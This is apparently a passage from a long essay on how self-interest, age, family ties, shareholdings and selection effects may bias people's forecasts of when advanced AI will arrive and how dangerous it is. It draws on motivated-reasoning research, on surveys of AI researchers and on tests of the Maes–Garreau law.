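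Shapira is one of the people Elmore criticises in the episode. He supports a pause, belongs to her organisation and credits her with bringing up uncomfortable truths, but he writes that he pushes back when she psychoanalyses people. His caution seems right. She called the philosopher Joe Carlsmith a sellout for joining Anthropic, yet Carlsmith had explained the move in a long post in which he put a significant probability on companies like Anthropic destroying humanity's future. Equity may have influenced what he did, but it had not made him sound relaxed about the danger. Elmore herself runs a group whose members and donors want a pause, so a critic could use her standard to discount her views too.

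### Parents and children

Care for children and grandchildren favours a later launch and care for parents an earlier one, and Bostrom thinks the two may be "roughly a wash" across the population. He can't tell whether friendship favours an earlier or a later launch, since the very old have lost many of their friends and the very young have not yet made many. If old people's interests get extra weight because old people are worse off, he expects a slight shift towards later dates, because the people they love are mostly younger.

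Concern for relatives need not balance within a particular family. The American men of 25, 50 and 75 in the worked case could be a son, his father and his grandfather. These are the best waits for the 50-year-old if he counts his relatives' expected years as much as his own:

| Whose years he counts | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Only his own | 9 years |
| His own and his father's | About 2 years |
| His own and his son's | About 12 years |
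| All three | About 4 years |

Counting both relatives more than halves his wait, but if the old man died tomorrow, the best wait for the other two would rise from four years to twelve.

A death may also affect someone's views on speed, even when faster progress can no longer help the person who died. Amodei's father died of a rare illness in 2006, when Amodei was in his early twenties. According to Big Technology, Amodei then switched his graduate work from theoretical physics to biology. Within four years (three or four, according to Fortune, 2025), the illness went from killing half its patients to being curable in about 95 per cent of cases. Amodei told the story while explaining why it angers him when people call him a doomer who wants to slow things down. "My father died because of cures that could have happened a few years [earlier]," he said.

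Faster AI can't save his father, so the loss gives him no self-interested reason to want it. The loss may make deaths caused by delay more vivid to him than to other people. He also had a reason to mention it, since it answered his critics. But he changed fields years before he worked on AI or owned shares in an AI company, which suggests that he did not invent the concern to suit his business. The concern has not led him to oppose every restraint on AI, since he has called for safeguards and argued against a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation.

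### Victor's three stakes

Victor, a hypothetical executive, is 70. He owns $30 million of shares in the AI company where he works and has 25-year-old twin sons. He accepts the assumptions of the worked case and expects a launch in five years if nobody changes the pace.

For Victor alone, the best wait is 1.1 years, so his age gives him an interest in speed. For each of his sons, the best wait is almost 20 years. If he counts each son's years as much as his own, his best wait is about seven years, and he should prefer a slight delay. An industry-wide pause would lower the value of his shares, but a licensing rule that only large companies could afford to meet might raise it.

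Suppose Victor tells a newspaper that he opposes a pause. Readers who know about his shares will probably think they explain his view, and readers who know his age may think he is afraid of dying too soon. If he supported a pause instead, his friends might say he was thinking of his sons, and his competitors might say his company was ahead and wanted to stay there. He could also have reached either view by studying the technical evidence. An observer would learn more from what he said after one of his stakes changed and the others did not, for instance after he sold the shares.

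## How an interest can shape a belief or a stated view

Victor's wish to live longer might change what he tells the newspaper without changing anything he believes. It might also change how dangerous he thinks AI is, without his noticing. Or it might have drawn him, years earlier, into an industry full of people who already expected AI soon. Only some of these effects would make his forecasts worse.

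### Saying what one wants, or hiding it

Victor could tell the newspaper that he is 70 and wants AI to arrive while he is alive to benefit from it. He could add that he puts the danger at 20 per cent and is willing to accept it. His interest would then affect only the speed he asks for, not his forecasts.

If he hides the motive, his private forecasts may be just as good, but the public doesn't hear them. He might say 2 per cent while believing 20 per cent. More likely, he would say nothing false but would leave out his age and talk about patients who will die during a pause. Ruth, the parliamentary adviser, did much the same when she mentioned only the early end of her forecast. An employee who thinks the danger is high may keep quiet because the company's press office would object.

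People who say things they don't believe sometimes come to believe them a little. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed experiments in which psychologists persuaded people to speak against their own opinions. In one, people who described a boring task as fun and exciting later rated it 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with a usual rating of about −0.45. In another, people who had endorsed a law limiting free speech became less opposed to it but still opposed it. The effect appears when people choose freely to speak and can foresee that doing so will cause harm. An executive who plays down a risk he believes in would meet both conditions, so he might come to believe part of what he says.

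Sincerity is useful to a person with an interest in promoting a view. *Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) cites the hypothesis that humans evolved the ability to deceive themselves because people who are convinced of something find it easier to convince others.

### Looking for a respectable reason

Kunda argues that people can't believe whatever they like. Someone who wants to reach a conclusion tries to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and gives up if the case is too weak. The bias enters through the search for evidence, when people recall facts that support the conclusion and combine them into new theories. They feel objective throughout and don't notice that they would have recalled different facts if they had wanted a different conclusion.

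In one set of experiments, Kunda and her colleagues led some people to think that extraversion was an advantage and others to think that introversion was. People were quicker to recall times they had shown the favored trait, and they rated themselves higher on it. But their memories limited how far their self-image changed, so extraverts still rated themselves as much more extraverted than introverts did, whichever trait they had been led to favor.

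But people can misremember in ways that flatter them. Bénabou and Tirole describe a study in which people took a short intelligence test and saw the questions again two months later, along with some new ones. When asked about the new questions, 56 per cent "remembered" answering them correctly and 9 per cent remembered getting them wrong.

Someone who wants AI soon may readily recall tests that machines passed earlier than experts expected, while someone who wants it late may recall the AI winters. Someone who would like p to be low can think of technological scares that came to nothing, and a campaigner can think of accidents that followed ignored warnings. All this evidence is real, and respectable forecasts of AI differ by decades, so people could probably shift their views a long way toward what they want before running out of good arguments. That is an inference from research on other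 subjects, much of it about how people see themselves.

An interest can shape a belief more when it comes before the evidence than when it comes after. In another experiment that Bénabou and Tirole describe, pairs of people read the same file on a traffic accident and predicted how the judge had ruled. Partners who knew which side they would represent before reading the file made very different predictions, but the gap was much smaller between partners who learned their side afterward. This gives some support to the Mechanize founder who said he had opposed a pause before he planned a company, although he has interpreted plenty of new evidence since then.

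Expecting to defend a judgement helps in a similar way, because it makes people rely less on first impressions. Kunda reports that this works only if people know, before they see the evidence, that they will have to justify their conclusions. A forecaster who has spent years collecting arguments for one date may, when asked for reasons, just present those arguments more skilfully.

Intelligence offers limited protection against motivated reasoning. According to Bénabou and Tirole, people who scored highest on tests of reflection and numeracy made fewer self-serving errors on neutral questions, but more on charged ones such as gun control. AI researchers' technical ability therefore does not guarantee that they judge the dangers of their own work impartially, and the same is true of their most intelligent critics.

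People can also avoid information they might not like. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease refuse a free and accurate test, and investors check their portfolios more often on days when the market is up. A developer who never reads the safety team's results would be doing something similar, as would a campaigner who ignores reports that a safety technique works.

### A higher bar for unwelcome evidence

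Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* recounts a well-known 1992 experiment by Peter Ditto and David Lopez. They told participants that a saliva test would show whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see whether it turned green. Some were told that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People who had been led to believe that no change meant they had the deficiency waited much longer before accepting the result.

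In a second experiment, people turned over cards with damning information about a student until they felt able to judge his intelligence. Those who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked him kept going, apparently hoping to find something good.

Bénabou and Tirole describe a study that measured a similar asymmetry. College students estimated average earnings in different fields and their own future earnings, and then learned the true averages. They raised their own forecast by $347 for every $1,000 by which they had underestimated the average, but lowered it by only $159 for every $1,000 by which they had overestimated the average.

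A person who hopes for AI soon might accept a graph of rapid progress at a glance but ask for three replications of an experiment in which a model deceived its users. A person committed to a pause might accept the experiment at once and look for errors in a study showing that safety training works. Each of these checks could be reasonable, but it would be biased to apply them to only one side's evidence.

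People can have good reasons for applying a double standard to evidence. A healthy person has reason to doubt a test that says she is ill, because the result is surprising as well as unwelcome, and waiting times alone can't show which of these made her doubt it. Someone who has studied AI for years may reasonably be more skeptical of a claim that contradicts most of what they know. It would be more suspicious if they also accepted weak evidence for conclusions they liked.

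Bénabou and Tirole consider anger when a belief is challenged another sign that the person is protecting it, since someone who wanted only to be accurate would welcome new data. Anger is a poor guide in arguments about AI, because challenges there often come with accusations of greed or recklessness, which would anger even people whose beliefs were impartial.

### Choosing whom to believe

Most people can't assess the technical arguments about AI, so they have to rely on someone else's judgement. Eminent researchers disagree, and quoting one looks respectable, so it is easy to build the plausible case that Kunda says motivated reasoning requires. Whether people want speed or a pause, they can follow experts whose view of the danger supports that preference. If someone quoted a researcher for years on how close AGI was, then stopped trusting him once he said it might kill everyone, that would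 suggest an interest was guiding their choice of expert.

Colleagues can make motivated reasoning worse. Investigators of the *Challenger* and *Columbia* space shuttle accidents found that NASA's managers had been unwilling to listen to outside experts, and that staff had reinterpreted worsening faults as acceptable. Bénabou and Tirole model how such denial spreads. If a person's colleagues will carry on regardless of warnings, that person is in more danger, so it becomes more painful to admit that the warnings are right. They expect this most in groups whose members share a fate they can't easily escape, and where disaster is rare but very severe.

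A laboratory that might build a catastrophic AI fits that description well. Even staff who can find another job can't escape a catastrophe that kills everyone. However, the model doesn't show that any laboratory is in denial. Campaigners face a different kind of group pressure, since those who become less worried may lose their friends.

### How much desire alone does

Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, found surprisingly little evidence that people generally expect what they want. They collected experiments in which researchers varied how desirable an outcome was and participants had no control over it. Most used games of chance. In the earliest, from 1951, children drew from packs in which a known share of the cards had pictures. When one card in ten had a picture, almost half the children expected to draw a picture if it would win them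 a point, and none did if it would lose them a point.

Adults showed a smaller effect. Across 12 samples, the odds of predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high when people wanted it. If half of them would predict a card they didn't want, about 69 per cent would predict it if they did. But when researchers asked how likely the outcome was, instead of what would happen, the effect disappeared, averaging 0.01 standard deviations across nine samples. Five experiments with more realistic events, such as darts and trivia contests, found a small average effect of 0.20 standard deviations, and their results varied a lot.

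*The desirability bias in predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2010) reports five experiments that supported an explanation called biased guessing. When people have to pick one outcome and have little to base the choice on, they lean towards the one they want. A forecaster who names a single year for AGI may be doing something like this. Asking for probabilities across several decades might therefore reduce this bias.

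The card games are only mildly reassuring about AI, though. A player who knows that half the cards are marked can work out the probability without consulting their hopes, but AI forecasters have no such known proportion to work from. Krizan and Windschitl also suggest that people restrain their optimism when they know that events will soon test it. This would do little to restrain a forecast for 2050, and even less to restrain a forecast that AI won't kill everyone, since nobody would survive to criticize it if it were wrong.

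Some other studies found stronger effects. Massey (2011) expected experience to make people better at telling likely outcomes from unlikely ones without making them less optimistic. Participants predicted sports results for a whole season, with rewards for accuracy, and were as optimistic about their favourite teams after four months as after four weeks. In an experiment that Bénabou and Tirole cite, people were randomly assigned to be "farmers" or "bakers" and asked to forecast the price at which they would later trade. They tended to forecast prices that suited them.

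Outside experiments, it is hard to tell whether a wish led to a belief or the other way round. Before the 1932 American presidential election, 93 per cent of Roosevelt's supporters but only 27 per cent of Hoover's expected Roosevelt to win. Wishful thinking could explain the gap, but so could voters coming to support the candidate they expected to win. Kunda cites a study in which people convinced that an event was likely came to see it as more desirable. Similarly, some people may want AI soon because they have concluded that it is safe, and others may come to favour it because they think it is coming anyway.

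### What the wish to survive would predict

In Bénabou and Tirole's account, people value some beliefs for their own sake because beliefs about the future feel good or bad long before it arrives. People give up some accuracy to keep these beliefs, usually without realising it, and they give up more when being wrong does them little harm. One person's estimate of the risk from AI has almost no effect on whether AI kills them, so they lose little by holding a comforting one. People also have more reason to deny bad news when they have already invested heavily in something the news would devalue, such as specialised skills.

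People who want to live may differ in which beliefs about AI they find comforting. An old man who hopes that AI will cure ageing might shorten his timeline and lower his estimate of the danger. A young woman who doesn't need rescuing might prefer to think that AI is both far away and manageable.

Comfort isn't the only thing people get from their beliefs, either. Some expect the worst to protect themselves from disappointment. Bénabou and Tirole describe successful students who tell themselves that earlier exams were easy, which keeps them working for the next one, and a safety researcher might find it motivating to believe that time is short and the danger great. A frightened person may simply find it hard to think about anything except the threat. The same wish to survive could therefore produce any combination of date and danger:

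| Response to the wish to survive | Expected date | Estimate of p |
|---|---|---|
| Hope of a cure for ageing | Earlier | Lower |
| Putting the threat out of mind | Later | Lower |
| Guarding against disappointment | Later | Higher |
| Alarm | Earlier | Higher |

A colleague's fear of death could explain their forecast, but it could explain the opposite forecast just as easily. To test the explanation, a critic has to say in advance which forecast the fear should produce. The Maes–Garreau law does this for dates by predicting that people will expect a hoped-for technology to arrive shortly before they die.

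### Who joins and who speaks

A field can also produce early forecasts even if none of its members reason badly. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect rapid progress are more likely to go into AI research, and that within AI, those who expect human-level machines soon are more likely to work on AGI. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, compared groups in the MIRI dataset, a collection of published predictions. The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI. AI researchers gave earlier dates than people outside the field.

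The samples were small, with 13 statements since 2000 from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, six from futurists and six from everybody else. AI Impacts thought the gaps between the groups' predicted dates probably set an upper limit on the selection bias, but acknowledged that AGI researchers might have given earlier dates because they knew more.

In an invented example of selection, a thousand students think carefully about when advanced AI will arrive, and 200 conclude it will be in each of five different years. Those who expect it sooner are more likely to join the field and, once in it, to speak in public.

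| Expected date | All students | Join the field | Speak in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 200 | 80 | 40 |
| 2040 | 200 | 60 | 15 |
| 2050 | 200 | 40 | 4 |
| 2060 | 200 | 20 | 2 |
| 2070 | 200 | 10 | 1 |
| Median | 2050 | 2040 | 2030 |

Newspaper readers would hear mostly about 2030, although the median student expects 2050 and nobody has exaggerated or changed their mind.

AI Impacts (2015) gives several reasons why people who expect AI sooner speak up more. They are more worried, publishers prefer alarming claims, and people like to announce opinions they think others don't share, though this last reason would also favour very late dates. The way predictions are recorded also favours early dates. Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which tests whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. The MIRI dataset recorded a prediction by Kurzweil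 but none by Kapor, who had only said that it wouldn't happen by then. In the data, median dates from public statements were less than a decade earlier than those from surveys.

These comparisons describe the AI field of the mid-2010s and earlier, and they don't show that the early forecasts were wrong. If AGI arrives close to the dates AGI researchers gave, selection will have filled the field with people who judged its progress better than everyone else.

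Selection may also affect views on danger and speed. One forum commenter argued that the people pushing hardest for faster AI are likely to be those who worry least about it, even if no one is in denial. A few unusually unconcerned developers could then impose a risk on everyone. The commenter added that a few unusually worried people could also delay the benefits for everyone, if they had the power to slow development.

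Self-interest can also work through selection. A person who wants to live for centuries may choose a career in AI for that reason. A survey might then find that AI researchers both want longer lives and expect AI to arrive early, even if that wish never affected anyone's forecast. But selection alone can't explain a forecast that changes after someone joins a company or receives shares.

### Participants who suspect themselves

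Some people in these debates have accused themselves of motivated reasoning. One forum author, trained in mathematics and computer science, had considered a career in AI safety. The author's skills already promised money, enjoyment and respect, so the only thing left to want was cosmic significance, which preventing human extinction would provide. The author also blamed language, because calling a car "self-driving" rather than "pre-driven" suggests a mind with intentions instead of a machine following its manufacturer's rules. The author further blamed the habit of giving probabilities as percentages, which makes it feel absurd to write down a very small number.

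After noticing these influences, the author became much more sceptical of AI risk, and found no argument for it convincing once it was restated in the plainer language. The confession is useful because it describes a reward for believing in danger that is unrelated to salary or fear. But it gives little reason to think the danger is small, because describing a system in duller words doesn't change what it can do. The author also suggested, in a rough draft, that AI safety work had less than a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of being effective, a claim that would need far stronger evidence than the discovery of a bias. Several readers asked for the technical arguments instead.

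Another participant, who had spent years researching cognitive biases, thought that people worried about extinction had plenty of emotional reasons to believe in it, including loyalty to their group and a wish to see their warnings proved right. But the participant thought motivated reasoning probably pushes harder towards speed, because most of the worried people love technology and think that successful AGI would save them and their families from disease and death. In the participant's view, they would be delighted to find a good argument that AGI was safe, and yet they argue against building it.

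The commenter who raised the selection effect disagreed, arguing that advocates of speed may want to dismiss the risks and advocates of a pause may want to dismiss the benefits. Because the risks and benefits are both large, the commenter saw no strong reason to think either side was more prone to bias, and preferred to argue about how much risk rapid development adds and how much its benefits are worth.

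The observation about technology-lovers is somewhat persuasive, because wishful thinking is a less likely explanation for a belief that disappoints the person who holds it. But the calculations of optimal delay weaken this argument. A 30-year-old who puts today's risk at 50 per cent and expects a launch in 2028 would gain from delay, so arguing for a pause serves her own interest as she sees it. Also, nobody has measured whether the hope of a cure for death is stronger than loyalty to friends or the wish to be proved right.

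### What a proven motive shows

Suppose someone proved that Victor's age and shares had affected his view of the danger. If he had said only that, after many years in the industry, he thought AI was safe, his listeners would have been relying on his judgement and should now rely on it less.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an impartial expert calls AI safe 80 per cent of the time if it is safe and 20 per cent of the time if it is dangerous. A listener who starts out undecided should be 80 per cent confident that AI is safe after this expert says so. Victor calls it safe 95 per cent of the time if it is safe, but also 70 per cent of the time if it is dangerous, so his assurance should raise her confidence only to 58 per cent. If he says that AI is dangerous, however, she should be 86 per cent confident that he is right, compared with 80 per cent if the impartial expert had said it. If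 Victor were so biased that he would call AI safe whatever the facts, she should ignore his assurance and keep her earlier estimate, rather than treat his bias as evidence that AI is dangerous.

A speaker's interest doesn't affect how good an argument is if listeners can check it for themselves. MacCoun (1998) describes a norm that the sociologist Robert Merton identified in science, that investigators' personal attributes are irrelevant to the merit of their work. If Victor repeats Bostrom's worry about computer hardware improving during a pause, the argument is as good as it would be from a 25-year-old with no shares. Similarly, AI Impacts expects selection to bias forecasts that rest on personal judgement, but not those that follow an explicit procedure others can verify.

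Real arguments usually contain some testimony. Victor may cite tests that his company hasn't published, or choose a rate of safety progress that his listeners can't check. If Kunda is right about how people build a case, everything he cites could be true and his argument could still be biased by what he didn't think to look for. His motive is therefore a good reason to look for evidence he missed.

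## Do predicted dates follow the predictor's own lifespan?

According to the Maes–Garreau law, people expect a technology they hope for to arrive just before they would otherwise die. Anyone with a list of forecasts and the forecasters' birth dates can check the claim, and people have done so, mostly informally, since 1993.

### What the law predicts

Kevin Kelly of Wired magazine named the law in a 2007 blog post, *The Maes-Garreau Point*. The Maes-Garreau Point is the last date on which a prediction could come true within the predictor's lifetime. Kelly's law is that "most favorable predictions about future technology will fall within the Maes-Garreau Point."

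Under this wording, a forecast fits the law whether it falls one year or forty years before the forecaster's death. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested a stricter version, in which people expect AI towards the end of their own lives. Someone who expects AI in the year he dies would fit this version perfectly.

In Kelly's version, most forecasters predict that AI will arrive sometime before they expect to die. In the stricter version, they predict a date close to their expected year of death, so a person who expects to die in 2070 predicts AI about twenty years later than a person who expects to die in 2050. If lifespan has no influence, predicted dates should neither rise nor fall with expected year of death.

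Kelly's version is a poor test of wishful thinking because many predicted dates can fall within the predictors' expected lifetimes even when the dates don't depend on those lifetimes. Suppose three people expect to die in 2045, 2060 and 2075, and all predict AI for 2040 because they read the same article. All three predictions fit Kelly's law, though none of the three people was thinking about death.

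Kelly also thought that people find it hard to imagine the world after their own deaths, so they place whatever they can imagine within their lifetimes. If so, even someone with no interest in living for centuries could predict a date within their own lifetime.

### Maes's talk and Kelly's list

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues looked forward to downloading their minds into computers. They expected the first superhuman AI to invent the method almost immediately, so they thought they only had to live until then. In 1993 she gave a talk in Linz, Austria, called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in a book passage that Kelly quotes, Maes had found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted mind downloading. She compared their predicted dates with the years in which they would turn seventy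 and found that the two matched for everyone.

This would be striking evidence if anyone could examine it, but Maes didn't write up her talk or keep the data. In the passage Kelly quotes, Brooks doesn't say how many people she found or how close the two dates had to be to count as a match.

With a researcher's help, Kelly then collected all the predictions of the singularity he could find and looked up the predictors' birth dates. Assuming that everyone would live to 100, he found that half the predictions put the singularity before the predictor's death. Even with that assumption, half is less than the "most" in his law. One forum commenter who knew some of the people on the list said that the dates attached to them ranged from misleading to grossly misleading.

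Kelly also thought the year 2040 supported the law, because it was the average date people gave for the singularity and most baby boomers will be dead by then. But he mentioned that forecasters also expected world population to peak and China's economy to overtake America's around that time. Neither event would keep baby boomers alive, so forecasters in 2007 may simply have favored dates about thirty years away.

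### The 2012 test

Armstrong and Sotala had a much larger dataset. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some idea of when human-level AI would arrive.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If a predictor gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if they gave a year with a 50 per cent probability, he used that year. He treated a survey as one prediction and used the median expert's answer. If someone predicted only superintelligence, or a machine slightly below human level, he used their date unchanged.

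Vaguer statements had to be interpreted, and the interpretation could decide whether a forecast fitted the law. Suppose a 30-year-old said in 2000 that AI would arrive "during this century". If he meant a range, the midpoint is 2050, when he would be 80, and his forecast seems to fit the law very well. It no longer seems to fit if he meant a deadline of 2100, when he would be 130.

Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's lifespan for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of these, or 22 per cent, put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death. They concluded that the data did not support the law.

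Sotala had posted an earlier version of the check online, which shows more of the working. He assumed that everyone would live to 80. Even Kelly's version fails on these figures. Of the 65 predictions Sotala could classify, 31 put AI before the predictor's death and 34 put it after. When he kept only each person's earliest prediction, 19 put AI before death and 27 put it after.

For 37 of the people, Sotala also listed the gap between the predicted date and the expected death. (He assumed that anyone already over 80 would die in the year of the prediction, which he admitted was "somewhat ugly".) His list gives this distribution:

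| Predicted arrival of AI | Number of people |
|---|---|
| More than 20 years before death | 6 |
| 11 to 20 years before | 3 |
| 1 to 10 years before | 7 |
| In the year of death | 2 |
| 1 to 10 years after | 5 |
| 11 to 20 years after | 4 |
| More than 20 years after | 10 |

The gaps range from 41 years before death to 184 years after it. Fourteen of the 37 fall within ten years of death, but this modest cluster could appear even if nobody was thinking about dying. Armstrong and Sotala found that just over a third of all the predictions put AI between 16 and 25 years away. A 60-year-old who gives the popular answer of 20 years will name the year he turns 80, whatever his reasons.

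A fair test would pair the predicted dates with the predictors' ages at random, count how many dates fell near the predictor's expected death, and compare that with the real data. When a forum reader asked how many predictions would fall within the predictor's lifetime under random pairing, the reply was that it looked like roughly the number in the real data. That was a judgement by eye, so it doesn't settle much. The law's five-year window is also a poor test of whether people hope AI will arrive in time to save them. It includes AI that arrives five years after the predictor's death, which is too late, and excludes AI that arrives seven years before it, which is early enough.

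Whether Kelly's version holds depends heavily on how long people expect to live. Of the 37 predictors, 18 would live to see the year they named if everyone dies at 80, counting the two who would die in that year. If everyone lives to 100, as Kelly assumed, about 27 would. Someone who believes in radical life extension might reasonably expect to live past 80, so the law is hard to test on the people it describes.

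The 2012 paper contains a known error, but it doesn't affect the lifespan test, which uses only dates and ages. Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column of their spreadsheet. They thought it recorded whether each predictor was an expert, but it recorded how the predictor had arrived at the date. The mistake undermines their finding that experts and non-experts make similar predictions.

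Grace's post also mentions a problem that matters more here, which is that several people, including Kurzweil and Brooks, appear in the data more than once. Their repeated forecasts aren't independent evidence. Sotala's list of 37 avoids this because he removed the repeats.

### Age and years of waiting

AI Impacts tested the law differently, by comparing people's ages with how long they expected to wait for AI. According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the project first reduced the 95 predictions to 65 by removing survey results, duplicates and entries that weren't really about general AI.

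If everyone lived to 80 and followed the stricter law, a 30-year-old would predict AI in 50 years and a 70-year-old would predict it in 10. The correlation between age and waiting time would be −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, so older people expected AI only trivially sooner.

With at most 65 predictions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.26 to 0.23. That range rules out the stricter law for the group as a whole, but not a weaker tendency. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* concludes that the law probably does not hold for human-level AI, but allows that some other effect may be masking it.

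At least two effects could plausibly mask a tendency for old people to predict AI in time to save themselves. People who worked in AI during the boom and collapse of the 1980s may have become wary of early dates, which would lengthen older forecasters' predicted waits. Young people who choose to work on AGI tend to expect it within their careers, which would shorten younger forecasters' predicted waits.

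AI Impacts gives another reason the law might hold elsewhere but not in this dataset. Mind uploading or the singularity might save a person from death fairly directly, but human-level AI would not. Maes studied colleagues who wanted to be uploaded, and Kelly studied predictions of the singularity. Many people in the MIRI dataset may never have connected AI with living longer, and so may have had no such reason to bias their forecasts.

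Most of these forecasters also chose to announce a date, and people who expect AI soon are more likely to do so. This probably makes forecasts within the forecaster's lifetime look more common than they are, which should favour Kelly's version. Even so, fewer than half of Sotala's 65 predictions fell within the predictor's lifetime, which is some evidence against his version.

### Why the young can't reveal the pattern

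A bias of this kind may be invisible in people who expect AI well within their lifetimes. Suppose that everyone lives to 80 and forecasts honestly unless the honest date would fall after their own death. In that case, they move it forward to the year they die. Suppose also that honest opinion at every age is evenly divided between waits of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 years. A sample of 100 people might then look like this:

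| Age | Number of people | Years left to live | Waits they predict | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 50 | 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 | 20 years |
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 | 20 years |
| 60 | 10 | 20 | 10, 15, 20, 20, 20 | 17 years |
| 70 | 5 | 10 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 years |

Among the 85 people aged 30 or 50, the correlation between age and waiting time is exactly zero. All of them have the bias, but it has not changed any of their predictions. Adding the 15 older people brings the correlation to −0.23, which is still within the range consistent with AI Impacts' data.

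The bias can't be as widespread as in the example, because about half of the predictions Sotala classified fall after the predictor's death. But it might affect a minority. If only a fifth of the people at each age had it, the correlation in the example would shrink to about −0.05, and a researcher would need nearly 4,000 forecasts, including many from old people, to have a good chance of detecting it.

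The test becomes weaker as forecasts get shorter. A 70-year-old who honestly expects AI in five years has no need to shift the date to fall within their lifetime. A group that expects AI this decade will therefore show almost no link between age and predicted date, even if everyone in it strongly wants AI to extend their life.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys include people who would never have announced a date on their own. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey that asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It received 352 responses. The analysis used seniority, measured in years since the start of a PhD, instead of age.

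Seniority did not predict the forecasts in an analysis that adjusted for gender, citations, question wording and the region where people took their first degree. One standard deviation of extra seniority went with a forecast wait about 10 per cent longer, the opposite of what the law predicts, but the true figure could plausibly be anything from 15 per cent shorter to 42 per cent longer.

This survey is a better test than the MIRI dataset in one respect. The researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance of such machines within 45 years, so anyone much over 40 might have been somewhat tempted to predict an earlier date. But few respondents were old, and the median career among respondents had lasted six years.

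Where researchers took their first degree mattered far more than how long they had worked. Those who took it in Asia expected these machines in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who took it in North America. A 30-year-old who accepted the North American figure would be 104 by then, so hope of being rescued by the machines doesn't explain that forecast well.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey from 2019, in which question wording also had a large effect. Some researchers were asked for the years by which human-level machine intelligence would be 10, 50 and 90 per cent likely. They predicted waits 57 per cent shorter than researchers who were asked for probabilities by fixed dates. Any effect of lifespan would have to be large to be noticeable among differences like these, and the public statements in the MIRI dataset weren't even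 answers to the same question.

The 2019 survey also included 49 people whose answers could be matched to those they gave in 2016. A person's expected year of death hardly changes in three years, so if forecasts follow lifespan, these people should have given about the same date both times. If people always think AI is a certain number of years away, the date should have moved three years later. Their combined date for an even chance moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the change was not statistically significant and can't rule out either explanation. But it gives no sign that researchers bring the date forward as they age.

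AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2022. Someone plotted the answers against years of experience and found almost no relationship, though the more experienced researchers again gave slightly later dates.

### Surveys of LessWrong readers

LessWrong's readers are closer to the people Maes had in mind. Scott Alexander, a blogger who surveyed them in 2011, found a median age of 25 and a median date for the singularity of 2080. According to an actuarial table one reader consulted, a 25-year-old could expect to live about another 52 years, until 2063. The typical reader would therefore die about 17 years before the predicted singularity. The median date in the 2009 survey was 2067, so by 2011 it had moved further beyond the typical reader's life expectancy.

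Only eleven of the 2011 respondents were over 60, but the shortage of old people matters less here than in the worked example. At least half of those who answered gave a date of 2080 or later, which is late enough that even a 25-year-old has a motive to predict an earlier one.

This comparison uses only the middle of each list, so it doesn't show what any particular 25-year-old predicted. Some readers may also have expected to live longer than the actuarial table implies. They were more educated than average, and a few hoped to live far longer. In the 2012 survey, readers' average estimate of the chance that someone already alive would reach the age of 1,000 was 25 per cent, and the median was 10 per cent. A reader who expected to live that long could predict almost any date and still expect to be alive for it.

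A participant in another forum discussion wrote that many people at the Singularity Institute had looked for a link between age and forecasts. If forecasts followed lifespan, young people would predict a later singularity, but the participant said, without giving figures, that young people in the samples did not systematically do so.

Maes thought that the wish to live on in a machine was mostly male, because pregnancy and birth give women a more concrete experience of making a copy of themselves. In the 2012 survey, men gave an average 24 per cent chance that someone already alive would reach the age of 1,000, and women gave 10.5 per cent. But men also gave higher probabilities for several unrelated ideas that resemble science fiction, such as the claim that we live in a computer simulation. The survey question also asked what people thought was possible, which may differ from what they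 wanted.

### Do people who expect good outcomes expect them sooner?

AI Impacts proposed another test of wishful thinking, one that doesn't depend on age, but didn't report a result with the proposal. If hope shapes forecasts, people who think human-level AI will be good for society should also expect it sooner.

The expert surveys asked researchers both for dates and for the likely long-run outcome. In 2016, the median researcher gave a 20 per cent chance that the outcome would be extremely good and a 5 per cent chance that it would be extremely bad, on the scale of human extinction. In 2019, the figures were 20 and 2 per cent. These medians can't show whether the hopeful researchers also gave early dates, which would require comparing each person's answers to the two questions.

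The comparison might still miss wishful thinking, because people who expect AI sooner can have a good reason to be more pessimistic. If safety research lowers the risk each year, as in the worked case, and two people disagree only about the date, the one who expects AI sooner will expect more risk. Wishful thinking would link early dates with optimism instead, and the two effects could cancel out.

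A link between optimism and early dates could also arise without motivated reasoning. An engineer who thinks intelligence is a fairly simple problem may conclude both that someone will solve it soon and that the result will be easy to control. The test would be more informative among people who believe safety research is making no progress. One ordinary reason to be pessimistic about early dates is that they leave less time for safety research, but that reason would not apply to this group.

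## Do people with more to gain from speed ask for it?

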